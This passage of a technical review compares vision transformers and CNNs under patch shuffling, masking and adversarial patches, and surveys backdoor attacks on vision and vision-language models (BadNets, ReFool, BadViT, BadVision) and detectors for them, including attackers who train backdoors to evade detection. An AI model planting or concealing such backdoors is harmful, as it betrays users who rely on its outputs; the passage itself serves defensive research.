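*Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* provides the most detailed figures on block size. It measured a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ten sizes of block, from 112 pixels down to 2, and averaged each result over five random choices of blocks. The shuffling procedure moves each selected block into the place of the next one, so no block stays where it was when all are selected. On unaltered photographs the two networks were almost equal, at 81.07% for the ViT and 80.85% for the ResNet. The table gives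 their accuracy with every block moved, together with the number of model patches that lie within a single block:

| Width of shuffle block | Number of blocks | Model patches within one block | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 4 | 196 | 76.41% | 77.42% |
| 56 pixels | 16 | 144 | 70.39% | 71.38% |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 196 | 62.27% | 57.69% |
| 28 pixels | 64 | 64 | 51.08% | 53.73% |
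| 16 pixels | 196 | 196 | 36.98% | 19.23% |
| 14 pixels | 256 | 0 | 4.13% | 11.14% |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 0 | 0.79% | 0.67% |

Comparing the rows for 16 and 14 pixels is close to a controlled experiment. The two shuffles look much alike to a person, but 16-pixel blocks leave every model patch whole, while 14-pixel blocks cut through every one. From 16 to 14 pixels, the ViT's accuracy drops by 33 points and the ResNet's by only 8, so the ViT goes from leading by 18 points to trailing by 7. The same reversal occurs on a smaller scale between 32 and 28 pixels. A two-pixel difference in block width can therefore determine whether shuffling hurts a ViT more than a CNN.

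In the 16-pixel row, the ViT lost 44 points from false positions alone, since every token's content was undamaged, so this model does depend on where its patches lie. The ResNet lost 62 points on the same images, where the false edges between blocks also affected it.

When only some of the blocks moved, neither model led consistently. With half of the 14-pixel blocks moved, the ResNet led by 51.29% to 35.77%. With about a third of the 8-pixel blocks moved, the ViT led by 54.29% to 43.44%, although at most about a fifth of its model patches escaped damage. The ViT also led by 49.99% to 26.55% when a sixth of the 2-pixel blocks moved, but moving such small blocks acts more like noise than like rearrangement.

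A further test measured whether the correct order affects the networks' confidence. It cut each photograph into quarters, produced all 24 arrangements and recorded which one the network classified with the highest confidence. The ViT was most confident about the original arrangement for 12.78% of the photographs, compared with 4.2% expected by chance. For ResNet-50 the figure was only 0.12%, so it was nearly always more confident about some scrambled version. Both networks still predicted the right class about 78–79% of the time. The ViT was somewhat more sensitive to order than the CNN, but neither needed the order of large pieces to recognise the object.

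### Black patches with a newer ResNet-50

The same study's results with black patches were very different from those Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021. With 65% of the model patches black, ResNet-50's accuracy was 65.77%, four points above the ViT's. In the 2021 study, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.1% with only half the patches black.

The two ResNets share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from training. PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use for ready-trained models, offers an older ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.130% and a newer one with 80.858%. The SSDI study reports 80.85%, which suggests that it used the newer version. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the improved training recipe, which, among other changes, erases random rectangles from the training images and pastes in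 pieces of other photographs. Training on images with holes should make a network less sensitive to black squares.

Alignment matters here too, and it puts the ViT at a disadvantage. The next table lists the SSDI accuracies and the number of model patches that would remain completely visible. For blocks that do not match the grid, this number is the expected average for randomly chosen blocks.

| Black blocks | Share of image black | Model patches fully visible | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
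|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 of 196 (16 pixels wide) | 65% | 68 | 61.75% | 65.77% |
| 32 of 64 (28 pixels wide) | 50% | about 58 | 67.09% | 73.84% |
| 128 of 256 (14 pixels wide) | 50% | about 12 | 46.11% | 71.85% |
| 196 of 256 (14 pixels wide) | 77% | fewer than 1 | 9.08% | 54.61% |
| 4,096 of 12,544 (2 pixels wide) | 33% | 0 | 45.19% | 38.46% |

The third row shows more of the photograph than the first, and ResNet-50 does better on it, as expected. The ViT does much worse, because almost every token now combines part of the photograph with part of a black square. In the fourth row it trails the ResNet by 45 points, the largest disadvantage for a ViT in any of these tests. Damaged content inside the tokens explains this gap better than broken relations between them. Partly black tokens do not always put the ViT behind, however. In the last row, where fine black speckles leave no patch fully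 visible, it still beats the ResNet.

### Whether black patches are a fair test of a CNN

Removing part of an image is difficult with a CNN because the network needs a value at every pixel. A black square removes information but also adds a shape with sharp edges. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects predictions. As they blacked out more 16×16 squares, ResNet-50 increasingly labelled photographs of all kinds "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". With a quarter of the image black, most of its wrong answers had little to do with the original class. This happened even when they removed the least important regions first. The network was responding to the pattern of squares and making poor use of what remained visible.

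A ViT allows patches to be removed without blacking them out. Jain and colleagues added the position embeddings, then deleted the tokens of the removed patches, so the remaining tokens kept their correct positions in the shorter sequence. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction, and when its prediction changed, it tended to be a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases, in which ViTs with deleted tokens classified a partly hidden object correctly and ResNet-50 misclassified the blacked-out version.

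Deleting tokens for the ViT but painting black squares for ResNet-50 makes the comparison unequal, so Jain and colleagues also tested the ViT with black squares. It did worse than with deleted tokens but still much better than ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had similar trouble when the squares were filled with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise. Blurring the removed regions instead reduced the problem but left some of their content visible.

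The test is fair if preprocessing really does black out part of an image, because the CNN then has to process the black squares. It is a misleading measure of how much a network depends on relations between patches, because a CNN that labels the image "crossword puzzle" is responding to the added squares. It also doesn't test the effect of giving patches false positions, since the visible patches stay where they were.

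### How much of the gap comes from training

Jain and colleagues give good evidence that architecture matters. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S on the same dataset with only random cropping and horizontal flipping as augmentations, so heavier augmentation cannot explain the ViT's advantage on images with black squares, although other parts of the training schedule differed. When they retrained both networks with half the patches removed from each training image, the ResNet became much more stable and the ViT hardly changed. Training could therefore give the ResNet a tolerance that the ViT got from its architecture.

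For shuffling, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared 12 networks and a group of human volunteers on 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. They cut each photograph into a 6×6 grid, with blocks about 37 pixels wide, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network retained:

| Network | Type | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
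| ResNet50, basic training | CNN | 27.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 60.6% |
| ResNet50, modern training | CNN | 61.8% |
| ViT | ViT | 63.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | CNN | 64.7% |
| Swin | ViT variant | 71.3% |
| DeiT | ViT | 73.0% |
| CLIP ViT | ViT | 75.8% |
| Humans | | 76.3% |

Better training raised ResNet50's score by 34 points, while only two points separated the well-trained ResNet50 from the standard ViT. If Burgert and colleagues had tested only the ResNet50 with basic training, the ViT would have appeared far superior. DeiT, Swin and CLIP ViT all retained more than any CNN, and some CNNs with modern training remained fragile, so training does not explain all of the differences between models. But these ViTs have about 87 million parameters and the CNNs at most 30 million, so size is another possible cause. With a coarser 3×3 grid, the well-trained ResNet50 retained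 94.3% and the ViT 93.0%.

Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs from those a ResNet50 classified most confidently, which makes the set easier than ImageNet as a whole. They also warn that some training augmentations resemble shuffling. A high score may therefore reflect training on similar images. The effect of shuffling also depends on what the photograph shows. In a separate test of a ResNet50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among those least affected, presumably because a small piece of each shows its distinctive pattern.

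In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) changed the training of ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from Transformers, and Swin, a ViT variant that limits attention to local windows. The paired models had similar size and accuracy. During training, the researchers replaced some squares of a 7×7 grid with squares from another photograph and mixed the two labels in proportion to the number of squares from each. This can teach a network to ignore pieces that do not belong.

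Without such training, inserting squares from other photographs hurt ConvNeXt much more than Swin, but ConvNeXt trained this way matched the original Swin. The training also improved ConvNeXt's performance under shuffling, which it had never included. The improvement over the original ConvNeXt grew as the blocks became smaller and exceeded 20 points, and the small ConvNeXt trained this way performed almost identically to the original small Swin. Swin gained little from the training in most tests but improved consistently under shuffling, so its tolerance of shuffling also depends partly on training.

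Lee and colleagues describe the original difference between Swin and ConvNeXt as incontrovertible, but their tests with more natural obstructions give it weaker support. When they pasted objects such as drones and skateboards over ImageNet photographs, the small Swin scored 60.4% and the small ConvNeXt 49.4%. When they photographed household items behind real blocks of wood and cardboard, ConvNeXt scored 48.4% and Swin 44.3%. ConvNeXt was also slightly ahead on a set of computer-generated scenes. Lee and colleagues consider black squares a poor substitute for real obstructions, because a real object has its own shape and texture.

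The dependence on block size and training may explain why *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* found that shuffling lowers clean accuracy more for ViTs than for CNNs. Training can also make ViTs less likely to classify shuffled images, as when Qin and colleagues used such images as negative examples.

### Encoders in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes tokens from an image encoder, usually a ViT, to a language model that answers questions about the image. CLIP ViT, which learned by matching photographs with captions, belongs to a family of encoders common in these systems. In Burgert and colleagues' test, CLIP ViT tolerated shuffling almost as well as the human volunteers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second.

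*Beyond Semantics* (2025) is one of several newer studies that disturb something other than the image. It shuffled the tokens passing from the image encoder to the language model in LLaVA 1.5 7B, a vision-language model. Accuracy on four sets of questions about images fell only slightly. But the encoder had already processed the intact photograph, so each token could carry information about its original position and surroundings. Shuffling the photograph itself would corrupt that information.

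*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing the information about order from the encoder's output made the models significantly worse at questions about spatial arrangement. Pixtral was a partial exception, apparently because its language model works out the order itself. The encoder's tokens thus seem to contain much of the layout information these models need, whatever order the tokens arrive in.

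*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) moved a whole picture to different positions in a larger composite image. In five vision-language models, the similarity between the encoder's output and the picture's caption stayed almost constant. Moving the picture preserves the relations between its patches, so this result does not show that the encoders would tolerate shuffled patches.

The SSDI study did give shuffled images to a vision-language model, the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but it measured whether the model's output mentioned the damage. Llama's descriptions mentioned something unnatural in 0.67% of cases when two quarters of the photograph were exchanged, and in 35.6% when 32 of the 196 model patches were shuffled. When researchers asked directly whether the image looked natural, 93% and 99% of the answers, respectively, reported a problem. Those high rates are hard to interpret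 because the experiment included no intact photographs to show how often Llama would label a normal image unnatural.

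## Shuffling patches to detect backdoors

Shuffling an image can break up the object in it while leaving a backdoor trigger intact. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues used this difference to build a detector of attacked images for ViTs. They also concluded from their experiments that shuffling lowers clean accuracy more in ViTs than in CNNs, the opposite of what Naseer and colleagues found on ImageNet.

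### How triggers respond to dropping and shuffling

Doan and colleagues used CIFAR10 (small photographs in 10 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels). They poisoned fewer than 10% of the training images in each dataset, then trained two ViTs (the original design and DeiT) and three CNNs (VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT, a ResNet designed for large-scale pre-training). All five networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which removes one common difference between ViTs and CNNs.

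Some of the triggers were local, such as the small square in a corner used by the BadNets attack. Others covered the whole image. ReFool blends in a faint reflection, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. BadNets and WaNet succeeded on at least 88% of attacked images in every network.

The researchers first dropped random blocks from the images. On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half the image gone, while the CNNs' accuracy fell much more. But dropping even a small part of the image sharply reduced the BadNets trigger's success rate on the ViT, and reduced it less on the CNNs.

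Shuffling, by contrast, greatly reduced the clean accuracy of a ViT carrying the ReFool backdoor but barely reduced the attack success rate, whatever the block size. In CNNs with the same backdoor, the two rates stayed closer together because shuffling disrupted the trigger more and reduced clean accuracy less. Doan and colleagues present these results as graphs and do not state how many points each network lost.

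A reflection covers the whole picture, so every shuffle block contains part of it. The trigger can still work after shuffling if the model recognises the pieces in any order, as it can with a photograph of corn. Doan and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn to recognise the trigger regardless of position, but they did not test this explanation.

### The detection algorithm

The detector first classifies the image as it arrived. It then makes *T* copies with randomly dropped blocks and *T* copies with randomly shuffled blocks, classifies them all, and counts how often the label changes. If *f* is the model and $R_d^{(t)}$ and $R_s^{(t)}$ are the dropping and shuffling in trial *t*, the counts are

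$$F_d(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(R_d^{(t)}(x)) \neq f(x)\right], \qquad F_s(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(R_s^{(t)}(x)) \neq f(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. The defender computes the same counts in advance for fewer than 1,000 images known to be clean. The threshold for dropping is the 90th percentile of their counts, and the threshold for shuffling is the 10th percentile. The detector flags a new image if its label changes unusually often under dropping, which suggests a local trigger, or unusually rarely under shuffling, which suggests a blended one.

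Repeating the trials makes local triggers easier to detect. Doan and colleagues got consistently good results by dropping about 10% of the blocks in an 8×8 grid, or roughly 6 of 64. A trigger that fits within one block is removed in only 9% of trials, but the chance of removing it at least once in 20 trials is 86%. A single label change is strong evidence of a trigger only if clean images almost never change label, as with a ViT on CIFAR10.

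The shuffling rule requires the opposite, that shuffling often changes the labels of clean images. If more than a tenth of these images never change label, the 10th percentile of the label-change counts is zero. No count can fall below zero, so the rule never flags anything. The rule therefore gives little protection to a model that withstands shuffling well.

The model's answer still comes from the original image, so shuffling does not reduce the accuracy users get. The defence uses the altered copies only to decide whether to trust that answer. For clean images, the drawbacks are false alarms and extra computation.

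### Detection rates

The table gives the percentage of attacked images the detector caught, followed by its true negative rate (the percentage of clean images it let through).

| Trigger and dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR10 | 90.1 / 99.5 | 91.9 / 96.2 | 88.1 / 62.9 | 88.8 / 89.3 | 90.0 / 87.7 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9 / 98.8 | 93.6 / 97.7 | 20.2 / 80.7 | 93.8 / 90.0 | 93.9 / 92.9 |
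| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 95.8 / 64.8 | 95.8 / 64.7 | 81.3 / 20.5 | 99.0 / 56.5 | 98.6 / 42.6 |
| ReFool, CIFAR10 | 90.0 / 83.2 | 66.8 / 81.5 | 18.0 / 82.8 | 48.9 / 89.3 | 79.1 / 66.9 |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1 / 95.6 | 83.6 / 93.6 | 80.0 / 98.5 | 80.2 / 96.6 | 83.3 / 92.1 |
| ReFool, TinyImageNet | 90.9 / 87.7 | 85.3 / 85.0 | 69.9 / 97.1 | 12.0 / 96.0 | 5.1 / 98.9 |

The largest contrast is in the last row, where the detector caught 90.9% of ReFool images with the ViT but only 12.0% with ResNet18 and 5.1% with BiT. The comparison is less clear because the detector was much stricter with BiT, wrongly flagging only 1.1% of clean images, compared with 12.3% with the ViT. A looser threshold would probably have caught more attacks with BiT, though the table does not show how many more. On GTSRB, the detector caught between 80% and 84% of ReFool images with each of the five networks, which is hard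 to reconcile with the paper's claim that the effect is unique to ViTs.

For BadNets, the main advantage of the ViTs was fewer false alarms. Doan and colleagues write that the detector wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images with ViTs, but on TinyImageNet it flagged about 35%. If the calibration images resemble the test images, the thresholds should limit false alarms to about 10% for each rule, or 20% for both together. The 35% rate suggests that the calibration images differed from the test images, or that the researchers used different settings from those they describe.

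In a second experiment, the defender had a poisoned training set and no images known to be clean. Doan and colleagues trained a model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), used it to find and remove suspicious images, and trained again on the rest. This reduced the local trigger's success rate to that of random guessing in both ViTs and CNNs. The ViT's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 86.46% when trained on all the images to 85.57% after retraining. BiT's fell from 80.99% to 72.34%, probably because the detector had also removed many clean images.

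The published version concludes that ViTs are robust to patch processing on clean data. The dropping results support this, but the shuffling results contradict it. If ViTs were robust to shuffling, the shuffling rule would also fail, because it relies on shuffling to change the predicted labels of clean images.

### Why the shuffling result differs from the ImageNet tests

Starting accuracy can explain part of the difference on TinyImageNet. A ViT that falls from 86% to 20% loses 66 points, while a ResNet18 that falls from 69% to 20% loses 49. But on GTSRB, the ViT, ResNet18 and BiT all started between 98.7% and 98.9% in the BadNets experiment, so starting accuracy cannot explain a larger loss there.

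The images also differed greatly in detail. CIFAR10 images are 32 pixels wide, but Doan and colleagues tested shuffle blocks up to about 60 pixels wide, so they must have enlarged the images first. If they used the usual input width of 224 pixels, a 16×16 model patch contains only about 5 original pixels from CIFAR10 or 21 from TinyImageNet, compared with 256 in an ordinary 224-pixel photograph. In the ImageNet tests, ViTs did best when shuffling left each model patch whole. An intact patch is much less useful if it shows only a blur of colour, so the model has to rely more on how the patches fit together. This explanation is plausible but is conjecture, because Doan and colleagues did not compare enlarged images with detailed ones.

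Block size could also have favoured the CNNs, because on ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost its lead over ResNet-50 when the blocks cut through model patches. Doan and colleagues did not require their blocks to match the model's patches, and most widths between 10 and 60 pixels do not. But detection with ViTs worked consistently when the blocks were about the size of the model patches. The labels predicted for clean images must have changed fairly often even when shuffling did little damage inside the tokens, so poor alignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

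Fine-tuning is another possible cause. Heavy augmentation may have given the DeiT models in the ImageNet tests some of their tolerance of shuffling. Further training on traffic signs or small photographs could weaken that tolerance, especially if the exact layout helps to separate the classes. Testing this would require comparing how the same ViT handles shuffled images before and after fine-tuning, which the study did not do.

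The dropping result also depends on which CNN is tested. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) tested many networks on images with 16×16 patches dropped. When enough patches were dropped to reduce ResNet-50 to 1.05% accuracy, the CNN ConvNeXt-B still scored 82.35% and ViT-B scored 82.08%. Doan and colleagues tested no CNN as modern as ConvNeXt, so their finding that dropping harms CNNs much more than ViTs may not extend to newer CNNs.

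### Later tests of the detector

In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested dropping and shuffling against new triggers on ViTs trained on a subset of ImageNet. Averaged over the attacks, shuffling lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points and dropping lowered it by 14.4. This agrees with the earlier finding that shuffling lowers a ViT's clean accuracy more than dropping does, but the test included no CNN.

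Their results do not support a simple rule that dropping patches defeats local triggers while blended triggers survive shuffling. The DBIA attack, whose local trigger is designed to attract the model's attention, still succeeded on 96.4% of images after dropping and 99.6% after shuffling. Liu and colleagues' attack can use copies of its trigger in many places. Its success rate fell to about 40% under either operation when the trigger was in a single patch, but remained at 96% or more with copies in 20 patches.

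Liu and colleagues also tested the full detector on four datasets. On average it flagged 10.34% of attacked images and 9.79% of clean ones, so it was hardly better than choosing images at random. It caught no DBIA images, although the shuffling rule should have flagged them because their labels almost never changed under shuffling. A shuffling threshold of zero would produce this failure.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, obtained far better results with the same method. It caught 90.6% of images from BadViT, another attack that uses a local trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 18.4%. Liu and colleagues reported detection rates between 0% and 35.4% for that attack, depending on the dataset. The two studies used different models and data, but another reason may be that only one of the detector's two rules worked in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Their false-alarm rate averaged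 about 10%, as expected if only one rule ever fired. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it ranged from 17% to 27%, closer to the 20% expected from two working rules. Even in those tests, the detector caught none of the images in one attack whose poisoned training images had correct labels.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested a backdoor planted in a DeiT-Small by editing its weights. The trigger consists of three small patches, any two of which are enough to activate the backdoor. The patch-processing defence lowered clean accuracy from 78.88% to 76.07%, but the attack still succeeded 93.14% of the time with two patches present and 100% with all three. Redundancy protects these triggers, as it does an object covering many patches.

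In *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) applied patch dropping and shuffling to Vim, a network that reads patches in sequence without self-attention. For a blended trigger, shuffling reduced the attack success rate from 86.4% to 47.7% and clean accuracy from 76.4% to 66.4%. The trigger survived much less well than Doan and colleagues found with ViTs. A trigger made of a faint pattern repeated in every patch still succeeded 94.1% of the time after dropping and 93.1% after shuffling. Models without self-attention can evidently also be sensitive to patch order.

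### Covering the region that drives the prediction

Dropping random blocks wastes most trials on harmless parts of the image. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) instead located the region that most influenced the prediction, covered it with a black square and classified the image again. For ViTs, they found the region by combining attention weights across layers with gradients, which measure how strongly each part affects the output. For CNNs, they used Grad-CAM, a method based on feature maps and gradients.

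They tested this on ImageNet with a hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears openly in the training images:

| Network | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 79.04% → 76.94% | 61.4% → 16.4% |
| ResNet50 | 73.94% → 63.53% | 34.8% → 37.2% |
| ResNet18 | 66.67% → 55.37% | 41.8% → 42.6% |
| VGG16 | 71.59% → 58.95% | 55.0% → 49.0% |

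This preprocessing lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points for the ViT and by 10.4 to 12.6 points for the CNNs. This goes against the claim that disrupting patches harms ViTs more, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the preprocessing covered a different region for each network. In the CNNs, Grad-CAM usually missed the trigger, and on clean images it may have pointed more directly at the object.

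Although the ViT was easier to defend, it was also easier to attack, with an average success rate over three attacks of 57.6% for ViT-Base and 39.8% for ResNet50. When Subramanya and colleagues trained a ViT-Small with fixed mixing weights in place of self-attention, attack success fell from 50.9% to 37.4% and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.7%. They suggest that fixed weights make it harder for a few trigger tokens to dominate the prediction. But when Lee, Tsai and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR10, attacks succeeded more often on ResNet18 than on DeiT, at 91.5% and 62.3% on average.

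Covering one region fails against triggers in several places. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ten copies of the trigger kept the attack's success rate at 99.99% or higher. The defence reduced the success rate of the *DF-LoGiT* attack to 14.38% with two trigger patches but only to 98.82% with all three, because the remaining patches were enough to activate the backdoor. It also did little against WaNet's warp, which has no single location. Success fell from 41.8% to 36.0%, compared with 39.6% when the square covered a random region.

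### Detecting triggers without altering the image

DetectViT, Huang and colleagues' detector, compares the attention heads within each layer without altering the image. On a clean image, different heads usually attend to different regions, and their attention is about equally concentrated. A conspicuous local trigger can draw nearly all heads to the same place. A blended trigger tends to make some heads attend to a few patches and others to almost the whole image.

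DetectViT measures these two patterns from the class token's attention to the patches. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the list of weights for head *h* in layer $\ell$, rescaled to sum to one, and let *H* be the number of heads. The two scores are

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_\ell \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'} \cos\left(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\right), \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_\ell \operatorname{Var}_h\left(-\sum_i a_i^{(\ell,h)} \log a_i^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

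The first score averages the similarity between every pair of heads in each layer and takes the highest layer average. Two heads have a similarity of 1 if they attend to the same patches in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The second score uses the variance in entropy across heads. A head's entropy is 0 when it attends to one patch and about 5.3 when it spreads its attention evenly over 196, so the variance is large when some heads attend to few patches and others to many.

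To set the thresholds, Huang and colleagues computed both scores for 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset, and added three standard deviations to each average. An image that exceeds either threshold counts as attacked. This table compares DetectViT with the method of Doan and colleagues:

| Attack | Model | DetectViT: caught / false alarms | Dropping and shuffling: caught / false alarms |
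|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | 100% / 1.58% | 90.61% / 18.42% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | 90.80% / 5.94% | 87.60% / 21.44% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 0.17% | 86.97% / 26.78% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 96.00% / 3.00% | Not applicable |

The first three attacks use local triggers, and BadVision blends a pattern over the whole image. The older method cannot handle BadVision because it counts label changes, and LLaVA produces captions instead of class labels. DetectViT was also about 50 times faster because it needs only one pass through the model. It took 0.012 to 0.016 seconds per image for the first three attacks.

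The two scores complement each other. The head-agreement score alone caught none of the BadVision images, while the variance score alone caught 96%. The false alarm rate depends on the calibration images, and for TrojViT it ranged from 3.7% to 20.3% across seven datasets and two sample sizes.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method and train the backdoor to keep the scores low. With BadViT, suppressing both scores did not prevent detection and reduced clean accuracy from 83.04% to 40.66%. With BadCLIP, detection fell to 0.32%, but attack success fell from 99.99% to 14.93%. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide these signals without destroying the attack. With BadVision, however, suppressing only the variance score eliminated detection, and the attack still succeeded on 35% of images.

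## Corrupted patches that attention ignores and patches that capture it

Damage to a few patches can leave a ViT's prediction unchanged or determine it entirely, depending on how much attention weight the damaged patches receive. Suppose all 197 tokens have a score of 0. Each has a weight of 0.5%, so even a badly damaged value barely moves the weighted average. If the damage raises one token's score to 8, its weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 196), or about 94%. Random noise is unlikely to produce a key that matches most queries this well, but an attacker can search for one.

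### Natural and adversarial damage under matched training

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested both kinds of damage on ViTs and CNNs with matched training. They paired DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18, and trained all four on the main ImageNet dataset with the DeiT recipe. Within each pair, clean accuracy differed by less than 3 points. They matched the training because they had found that two normalisation techniques alone could considerably change how easily a patch attack fooled a ResNet18.

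For natural damage, they applied 15 types of corruption at the highest severity to randomly chosen model patches. For adversarial damage, they replaced whole model patches with pixels optimised against the network under test. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images misclassified after the damage, out of those that both networks in a pair had classified correctly.

| Damaged model patches (of 196) | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
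|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, natural | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 96, natural | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 160, natural | 22.1% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 56.4% |
| 196, natural | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

The ViTs did better in every row with natural corruption and worse in every row with adversarial patches. A single adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small more often than severe corruption of the whole image did.

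The ViTs' advantage under natural corruption was largest when some patches remained intact. With 160 corrupted patches, DeiT-small's fooling rate was 21 points lower than ResNet50's, but with all 196 corrupted, the gap was 11 points. This fits the idea that attention shifts to intact patches, since a fully corrupted image has none. The borders between corrupted and clean patches, which are also absent from a fully corrupted image, may also have hurt the ResNets, as the edges of black squares did in other tests.

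### Evidence that attention is responsible

To test whether adversarial patches attract attention, Gu and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel influenced the network's score for the correct class. The patch accounted for just 1.98% of the total influence in DeiT-small, though this was about four times its share of the image. In ResNet50 it accounted for 0.42%, slightly less than its share. Influence on the output measures attention weight only indirectly.

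The evidence that attention moves away from natural corruption is weaker. It consists mainly of example attention maps, in which DeiT attended less to corrupted patches on the main object. ResNet's feature maps for the same images hardly changed.

Comparing architectures gives better evidence. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. One adversarial patch fooled it on 31.36% of images, about the same as ResNet50, so splitting the image into patches cannot by itself explain the ViTs' weakness. Swin was also about as robust as the CNNs, perhaps because a single patch can directly affect only the tokens in its own attention window in each layer.

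The attack depended on exact alignment with the patch grid. A finished adversarial patch fooled DeiT-tiny on only about 2.5% of images when the researchers moved it by one pixel, but on about 29% when they moved it by 16 pixels, so that it filled a neighbouring model patch. For ResNet18, both rates were below 1%. Small shifts can therefore disable a ready-made patch, but they protect less against an attacker who designs one for an unaligned position. Such patches still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images.

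### Smoothed attention

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues proposed smoothed attention, which divides every score by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il}/T)}$$

In the opening example, a temperature of 2 halves the adversarial token's score from 8 to 4 and reduces its weight from 94% to 22%. The same temperature also makes attention less concentrated when concentration is useful. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, it reduces the largest weight from 0.867 to 0.665. In the reported tests, smoothing made the ViTs more robust to adversarial patches and rarely reduced clean accuracy. It barely helped Swin, as expected if a single patch could not dominate Swin's attention even without smoothing.

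*PatchGuard* (2025) also links concentrated attention to vulnerability. It divided brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in the last layer of a ViT-Base. The groups with broader attention were less vulnerable to attack, whether the model was trained normally or on attacked images. This is a correlation, and scans that produce broad attention may differ in other ways.

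Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that differential attention, which is designed to cancel attention to irrelevant patches, can make a model easier to attack. It computes two tables of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of one, initially 0.8, from the other. At 0.8, if a small disturbance changes both tables by the same amount, their difference changes by only 0.2 times that amount when they move in the same direction, but by 1.8 times when they move in opposite directions. Attacks, including adversarial patches, generally succeeded at least as often as against standard attention, though the gap was small on ImageNet and stacking more layers reduced the effect of small perturbations.

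Other defences try to suppress the adversarial patches themselves. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) builds a median filter into a ViT. The model reached 46.3% accuracy on images with four adversarial patches and 79.8% on clean images. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random transformations to tokens it selects.

### Attacks on one token

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, reported that ResNets were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than ViTs when an attacker could alter one token. The gap depends on the ResNet. ResNet-101 classified 49.5% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 13.6% for a standard ViT and 17.3% for DeiT. ResNet-50 classified only 19.9% correctly, and its small lead over DeiT could be due to chance because there were just 300 test images. When the altered area was smaller than a token, the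 ViTs did as well as the ResNets or better.

A later study, Joshi, Akula and colleagues' *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, used 10,000 images and newer models:

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one attacked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | 80.10% | 38.33% |
| ResNet101-D | CNN | 82.10% | 54.53% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | CNN | 86.72% | 64.47% |
| DeiT3-Base | ViT | 83.61% | 44.87% |
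| ViT-224 | ViT | 85.03% | 59.46% |
| BEiTv2-Base | ViT | 86.27% | 52.05% |
| Swin-Base | ViT variant | 85.11% | 73.11% |

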